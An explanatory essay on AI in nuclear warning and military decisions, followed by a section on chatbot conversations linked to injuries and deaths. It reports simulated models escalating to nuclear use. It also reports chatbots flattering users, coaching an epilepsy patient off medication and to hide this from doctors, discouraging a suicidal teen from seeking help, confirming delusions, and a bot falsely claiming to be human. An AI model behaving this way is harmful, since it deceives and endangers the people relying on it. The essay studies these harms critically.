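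According to a U.S. Senate report, the warning system consisted of sensors, the computers and links that processed and carried their data, and the command posts that received the results. Both errors arose in the computers and links. The officers could check the sensor data directly, but someone who saw only the processed data would have been much less likely to spot either error.

After the 1980 alarms, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, sent President Carter a memo, which Time summarises. He accepted that the automated parts of the system would sometimes produce misleading warnings, but said that nobody would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data. He was relying on people to make up for equipment that the government knew was poor. GAO, Congress's auditors, blamed bad management and inadequate computers in its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*.

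### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Ground radar could not yet detect missiles so far away, so it could neither confirm nor rule out an attack. Petrov had about five minutes. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

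Petrov later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. His job was to report attacks, not to order a launch, so his superiors might have caught the error if he had passed the warning on. Much of the story depends on his own account, given years later.

### The USS *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry gives a slightly more complicated account. Aegis had recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and using a military one.

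The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first considered the plane a possible threat, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. He had some independent evidence available. The flight was in the published timetable, and the captain of a nearby American frigate, who was following the same plane on his own radar, did not think it was a threat.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, along with an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. The software classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. Britain's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They received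 no identification signal from the jet, and because some of their communications equipment had not arrived, they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

The crews that made fatal mistakes had less time than the officers who avoided them, though these are only a few famous cases and time was not the only difference. A person is a much better safeguard when it is safe to hold fire. In 1979 a short wait was useful because real missiles would soon have appeared on radar, but the captain of the *Vincennes* believed he might lose his ship if he waited.

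### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose that a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or one in 1,000.

In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is one in 100, it is

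0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

An AI system could contribute to a disaster without raising any alarm itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it misreads some troop movements, and its summary convinces a president that the chance of an attack today is one in 100 when it is really one in a million. If an ordinary false alarm follows, the president will be 91% sure that it is real.

A second sensor would help. If it misses only one real attack in 100, a negative reading from it would lower the 91% to about 9%. A single fault that affected both sensors would remove most of this benefit.

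### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on a wrong output or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it deserves trust. The *Vincennes* crew's error was closer to algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice in a simple military task. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The advice came from either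 an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Willingness to follow AI therefore seems to rise with a little familiarity and then fall with more. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

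In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the civilians switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, an estimated 18.2% of civilians and 8.3% of cadets followed it, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI.

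Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The total used to calculate it matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include participants who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' encouraging result, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds correct compared with 52% for the civilians, where guessing would score 50%. They took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also students identifying pictures, with no lives at stake.

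The random advice also matters because earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore be least likely to question an error from a warning system that has been right for ten years.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what language models choose when they play national leaders. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries for 14 days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), the study used eight countries, 27 possible actions and three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each simulation. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.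 The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. These models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

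| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, although it had already chosen a major nuclear escalation each time. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

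*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The share that actually used them ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

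Arithmetic explains part of the gap between these results and Payne's. His games averaged about 16 turns, so a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so in about 27% of games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in the table. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and from the game itself, in which each side reacts to the other's threats and there is always a winner. The rate of nuclear use depends so much on the setting that neither figure is a model's natural rate.

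The answers also varied when the setting stayed the same. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This variation could protect a careful adviser, who would ask several times and notice the disagreement, but an adviser who already wanted a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

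### How far a user can reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter show that users without technical skill can make a model much less aggressive. They reran the neutral version of the 2024 simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each country's actions for escalation. The average score was initially 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by up to 48%. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%, to 2.76.

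Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt. They were already rare without it, averaging 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because earlier studies had used the models without such precautions.

This is a good reply to the claim that language models inevitably escalate, but a weaker argument that they are safe to consult. The experiment covered one small model, with ten runs for each setting, and did not measure whether the less aggressive choices were good ones. If adding fewer than 50 words can make a model less aggressive, adding a few different words might make it more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and raising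 the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, while the other five models showed no significant change. An official writing a prompt during a crisis may well include such sentences simply because they describe the situation.

### A simulated leader and an advised leader

In the simulations, a model that plays a president makes the decision itself. A real president would have other advisers, could ask for more information, and would live with the consequences. The simulations therefore don't show how often a leader helped by a model would use nuclear weapons.

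To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often the model gives bad advice in a realistic crisis and how often the advice changes the leader's decision. The simulations give a rough idea of the first. The aircraft experiments measure the second, but for a task that takes a few seconds. Multiplying the two results would give a number that looks precise but has very little meaning. Jensen and colleagues, who do not support using language models for nuclear decisions, call for studies of people and models working together.

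A model can also influence a leader who rejects its recommendation. If the model lists four options and leaves out a phone call to the other side, the leader may choose the mildest of the four and never consider the call. The simulations measure choices from a list that researchers wrote, so they can't detect this effect.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in whether they cover only the decision or also the information behind it.

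The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* compiles official statements on human control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy statement in Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 covers checking and executing orders, but does not mention the reports that lead a president to give them.

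In May 2026 the Trump administration renewed its predecessor's promise, saying that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. India had given an assurance of human control in February 2026, and Russia told this year's conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

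None of these statements defines what "in the loop" requires. The phrase covers both an officer who checks the raw satellite data and one who forwards a model's summary without reading it. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association had found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. The promises should still make it harder for a government to automate a launch openly, but they do much less to ensure that the people in charge have accurate information.

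### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The nuclear promises don't cover conventional weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on AI in those weapons. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he did not rule them out forever. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for the uses Anthropic had refused, and that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

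In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should make military policy. But a lawful use of AI can still be unreliable, and Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each target. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the military can buy a model from another supplier.

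### When approval becomes a formality

Some critics expect that human approval will still be formally required but will lose most of its value. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI will leave commanders less time to think and may give them a list of options that omits more creative solutions. He adds that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, and that AI systems often appear confident when they are wrong. He considers a human in the loop necessary but not sufficient.

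The way armies now choose targets gives this argument some support. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The US military has reportedly relied on the same system to attack thousands of targets in its war against Iran. If 20 people spent ten hours a day only checking proposed targets, each target would get 12 minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets a day, and 2.4 minutes at 5,000.

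However, quick approval doesn't by itself prove that human review is meaningless. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets that a system called Lavender had generated in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders knowingly accepted some rate of error, and giving operators more time to check targets would not necessarily have changed it.

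A military could test how carefully its officers review software recommendations by inserting known errors during exercises and counting how many they catch. Airports run a similar test on baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into scans. A low rate of refusals in ordinary use is harder to interpret, since the officers could be careless or the recommendations could be good.

### How AI could improve warning

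AI might also have prevented some of the mistakes in this history. A program that compared NORAD's displays with the raw sensor data could have flagged the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within seconds. On the *Vincennes*, a clear alert that the plane was climbing might have saved 290 lives. Software doesn't get frightened or tired, and it can process far more data in six minutes than an officer can. If it finished the routine checks sooner, people would have more time to decide.

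The main difficulty is that no country has data from a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to train and test such a system on simulations, and it could fail under conditions the simulations left out. Petrov's satellites were also meant to improve warning, and they failed because of an unusual angle of sunlight.

If the system is allowed to raise alarms, it adds a new source of false ones. If it is only allowed to point out disagreements between sensors, it can't start a false alarm, but it could cast doubt on a genuine warning. A country can tolerate some delay if it can retaliate from submarines after an attack, but very little if it plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land. This is one reason Kimball wants the nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

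## Can talking to a chatbot lead its user to injury?

Talking to a chatbot can lead its user to injury, but nobody knows how often it does. A man in Seattle accidentally poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT about his diet, and several families have sued OpenAI or Google over deaths that followed long conversations with a chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from single cases like these. Chatbots also give many people sound advice and comfort, so the cases can't show whether the overall effect is good or bad.

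Someone who asks a chatbot about their medicine late at night may not check the answer with anyone, whereas the officers at NORAD could phone a radar station when they doubted their screens.

A conversation can contribute to an injury in three main ways. The user may follow wrong health advice, or the chatbot's replies may strengthen suicidal thoughts or confirm a delusion (a false belief held despite clear evidence against it). A delusion can also lead the user to attack another person.

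| Person | Outcome | Evidence about the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 60 | bromide poisoning, recovered | what he told his doctors |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | fatal accidental overdose | extracts in a lawsuit |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | died after stopping her epilepsy medicine | a lawsuit and a newspaper's review of the messages |
| Adam Raine, 16 | suicide | messages in a lawsuit, and OpenAI's reply |
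| Suzanne Adams, 83 | her son killed her and then himself | chats the son posted online, and a lawsuit |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | suicide | a lawsuit, and Google's reply |

Lawsuits contain allegations, and a complaint naturally quotes the messages that support the family's case. (In the US, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988. Many other countries have similar crisis lines.)

### Wrong health advice

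*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man with bromide poisoning. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the doctors detained him. He later explained that he had read about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought on the internet after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide, once a common sedative, builds up in the body and can cause psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. The bromide level in his blood was about 230 times the normal maximum. He recovered during three weeks in hospital.

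The injury is well documented, but the chatbot's part in it is not, because the doctors never saw the conversation. The reply the patient remembered was probably about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Unlike the doctors, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that ChatGPT suggested the swap.

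ChatGPT probably gave the man the idea of using bromide, although a web search might have done the same. He wanted a salt without chloride, which ruled out potassium chloride, the usual substitute, and few people would think of bromide unaided. He might still have come to harm without ChatGPT. He also distilled his own water, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) suggests that a psychiatrist would ask about earlier, undiagnosed paranoia. The same article lists people who got bromide poisoning without any AI, from a stomach remedy, bath salts or several litres of cola a day.

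Sam Nelson, a student in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in 2023. When he asked about drugs, it at first refused to help and warned him of the dangers. His parents allege that this changed when GPT-4o, a newer model, arrived in 2024, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. They allege that on 31 May 2025 he mentioned nausea from a herbal drug, and ChatGPT suggested a prescription sedative he hadn't asked about. The combination of both drugs and alcohol killed him, according to the lawsuit as reported in Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

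In one exchange quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT did warn him about a dangerous mixture. Such warnings may have made its other advice seem more trustworthy. OpenAI replied that he had used a version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

### Bowen Wan

Wan's case is the best documented. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice*. She was a software engineer in Seattle who had lived with epilepsy for more than a decade. After Amazon laid her off, she worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, was slowing her speech in job interviews.

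In January 2026, a woman asked ChatGPT about taking less of her epilepsy medication. The first replies recommended medical supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* reports that within hours, the replies were praising her for no longer relying on a doctor's prescription. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule that ended the medication in about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors.

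Wan expressed worry about the reduction at least 158 times. The chatbot sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional, but many of its replies did not. In one, it explained a memory lapse as the brain's "low-power mode". On 9 February she reported a seizure, and when she later asked whether to restart the medicine, the chatbot told her to stay at zero. She died around 12 February.

City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner attributed the daughter's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such deaths occur in roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medicine, so she might have died even without the taper. But uncontrolled seizures greatly increase the risk, and her blood level of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, was only about one-fifth of the lower limit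 of the usual range. Her neurologist said telling her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice.

It is harder to know whether she would have stopped the medicine without ChatGPT. She had a strong motive of her own, and months earlier she had asked about cutting up antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. But someone who keeps expressing doubt for weeks seems unusually open to being talked out of a plan, so the reassurance looks important.

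OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan is believed to have died.

Wan's parents want OpenAI to put advice on prescription drugs off limits. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their argument that OpenAI already bars its models from reproducing copyrighted text, a rule users can't override, while its guidance on medical advice carries less authority. This is a good argument that OpenAI could have imposed a firmer limit, but it doesn't show that a complete ban would save lives. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and some of them may have symptoms they would otherwise ignore. A narrower rule against helping users plan how to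 stop a prescribed medicine without a doctor would have covered Wan's case and restricted other users much less.

### Tests of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants had to name a likely condition and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

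When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%, no better than the comparison group on either measure. Many left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several in the model's reply. A model's exam score therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens when an untrained person consults it.

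This trial is especially useful because its comparison group provides an estimate of how people would have decided without the chatbots. On average, the chatbots neither improved decisions nor clearly made them worse. However, the participants were healthy people reading about invented patients, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it that year in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied details such as the patient's sex and relatives' opinions, producing 960 responses. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, the advice was not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but for some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes,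 it advised an appointment within a day or two instead of going to hospital. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and a real patient could describe new symptoms as they appeared, so the 52% is not the share of real users who get dangerous advice. The test also doesn't show how many of the same patients would have gone to hospital without the chatbot.

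### Encouragement of suicidal thoughts

Adam Raine used ChatGPT for just over six months before his death in April 2025, first for schoolwork and later to write about wanting to die. His parents allege that the chatbot advised him on suicide methods, offered to draft a suicide note and displaced his relationships with family and friends (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*). When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave one.

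That reply may have mattered more than any information about methods. He could have found such information elsewhere, but a web page could not have responded to his particular idea for getting help and discouraged it.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court filing, it said that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he found information on a suicide website and from another AI service. It said that he got around warnings by presenting his questions as fiction, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted.

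The 100 referrals are compatible with his parents' account, since one long conversation can contain many good replies and a few very harmful ones. They also suggest that the software repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation. His history of suicidal thoughts is a stronger point for OpenAI, because it means he was at high risk whatever ChatGPT did. But a bad reply is also most dangerous to people at high risk.

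An earlier lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. He had become strongly attached to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother alleges that the service contributed to his death. The company has since added a model designed for teenagers.

### Agreeable replies and long conversations

Chatbots tend to agree with their users partly because of how developers train them. People compare possible replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy.

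*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested eleven models and found that they approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments about personal conflicts, participants who received flattering replies became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

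OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Nelson, Wan and Raine all used GPT-4o. But the model was ChatGPT's standard one for more than a year, so many users who died in that period, for any reason, would have used it.

The length of a conversation matters because a model generates each reply from the text so far. After hundreds of messages in which a chatbot has supported a plan, more support fits the pattern better than a sudden refusal. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long exchange its input may no longer include an early warning. OpenAI told Duffy that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions".

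Repetition alone would be a problem even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose that a safeguard works 99 times in 100 and that a user raises a dangerous subject 158 times, as Wan did. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁸ ≈ 0.80.

If a safeguard works 999 times in 1,000, the chance is still about 15%. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because one bad reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next. For the same average failure rate, fewer conversations therefore go wrong, but those that do contain many bad replies.

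Wan exchanged 10,761 messages with ChatGPT in September 2025, according to the complaint. That is about 360 a day, or one every two or three minutes she was awake. Such heavy use could cause trouble or result from it. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

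### Delusions

The best medical evidence on delusions is a case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025). *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the conversations and found that the replies had encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Her delusions cleared with treatment in hospital but returned about three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medicine and gone back to using chatbots heavily.

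She had also slept very little and was taking a prescription stimulant, either of which can help bring on psychosis. Pierre lists lost sleep as a possible risk factor, along with heavy chatbot use and treating a chatbot as godlike. Pierre and colleagues consider it unresolved whether chatbots worsen existing delusions, start new ones, or both. A chatbot could also contribute indirectly by keeping someone awake.

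Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology manager in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online, so part of the evidence was public before anyone sued. In one conversation, ChatGPT's reply rated his risk of delusion as "near zero". In another, its reply affirmed his claim that his mother had put drugs in his car's air vents.

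Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at Adams, his mother (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the claims. Police had recorded Soelberg's heavy drinking and suicide threats since 2018, long before ChatGPT existed. The chats are good evidence that ChatGPT's replies confirmed his beliefs about his mother, but not that he wouldn't have harmed her without those replies.

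In a similar case in Maine, a man killed his wife and injured his mother in February 2025. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed his wife had become part machine. As with Wan, his heavy use could have been a sign of his illness as well as a cause of it.

Jonathan Gavalas of Florida was going through a divorce when he turned to Google's Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gavalas came to believe Gemini's voice was his conscious "AI wife" and that she was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. O'Brien reports that in late September 2025 he went there with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck. No truck came and nobody was hurt, but he killed himself a few days later. According to the lawsuit, Gemini had drafted a suicide note that described his death as joining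 his AI wife in another universe.

Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. According to Fortune (2026), the lawsuit alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and that there were no safeguards at all. The claim about safeguards conflicts with Google's account, but the claim about detection may not, because a model can give a helpline number while a separate monitoring system fails to alert anyone at the company. Google's records should show whether this happened.

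Users who aren't psychotic can also act on a chatbot's false claims and get hurt. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had begun having episodes of confusion, chatted romantically with a Meta chatbot that repeatedly claimed to be a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and he died of his injuries.

### Psychiatric records and OpenAI's estimates

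Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in a Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose notes suggested harm from chatbot use (*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, 2026). Worsened delusions were the most common problem, and the notes also mentioned suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Other patients seemed to have benefited, for example by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms.

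The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total. The share of patients who had such problems is probably higher, because a case appears only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a member of staff wrote it down. But some of the 38 may not be cases of harm, because a note doesn't prove that the chatbot made the patient worse.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these estimates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

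These figures show how many troubled people use ChatGPT, not how many it has made worse. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide over a year, so any service with 800 million users will have many suicidal people among them. The figures also come from software that classifies messages, and this software can miss people who hide their intentions and flag others who are writing a novel.

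OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave replies that met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations in which models were likely to fail, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would not show how many people received inadequate replies. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and measured the replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

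### Trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms

Some chatbots have helped people with mental illness in controlled trials. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on conversations written for therapy. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the rest were on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average in those who used Therabot and by significantly less in those on the waiting list.

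An older chatbot, Woebot, gave mostly scripted replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In a 2017 trial with 70 young adults, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile found that two weeks with Woebot reduced depression more than an e-book about the condition did.

These trials are better evidence of cause and effect than any of the deaths, because participants were randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not. The results may not carry over to ordinary chatbots, since Therabot's developers designed it for treatment and staff monitored its conversations so that they could step in. People on a waiting list also know that they are getting no treatment, which makes almost any treatment look better by comparison. A trial with 210 people is also far too small to detect an effect on suicide. ChatGPT could relieve mild depression in many users and still be dangerous to a few who are severely ill.

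### Why a list of deaths cannot settle the question

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. If a chatbot has 800 million users who die by suicide at that rate, the expected number of deaths is

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

even if the chatbot has no effect at all. That is nearly 1,400 a week. Because the 800 million are weekly users, most of those who die will have used the chatbot within about a week of their deaths, and some will have discussed suicide with it.

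The 72,000 is a rough figure because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and income, and lonely or depressed people may use it more than others. A different rate would change the total, but the basic problem would remain.

If the chatbot raised or lowered suicides by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. Public lists of deaths linked to chatbots contain a few dozen names at most, over several years, which is compatible with either effect. If a chatbot caused 30 deaths in a year and prevented 100, the 30 families might find the conversations and sue, but the 100 survivors would probably never make the news.

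A list can still reveal particular faults, such as a reply that tells a boy to hide his plans from his family, and a company can fix these faults without knowing the overall effect. A list can also show that a kind of harm happens.

About 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so 800 million users would include about 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots caused none. Many of them would talk to a chatbot about their delusions, just as earlier patients wrote letters or called radio stations.

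National death statistics can't settle the question either, because suicide rates vary by a few per cent from year to year with the economy, access to lethal means and other causes. That variation would easily hide a change of 1%, or 720 deaths in a total of 72,000. A change of that size would stand out if chance were the only other source of variation, since chance typically moves such a total by about 270 (its square root).

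### Data that could reveal an effect

A large trial could avoid these other influences by assigning users at random to two versions of a chatbot. Deliberately giving some people weaker safeguards would be unethical, but a company that introduces a new safeguard gradually could choose at random who gets it first. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual level of significance, the trial needs about

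31 / (ln *r*)² deaths,

where *r* is the ratio of the two groups' death rates and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10% difference (*r* = 1.1), that is about 3,500 deaths, or 38 million users followed for a year. For a 1% difference it is about 317,000 deaths, which would take 3.5 billion users.

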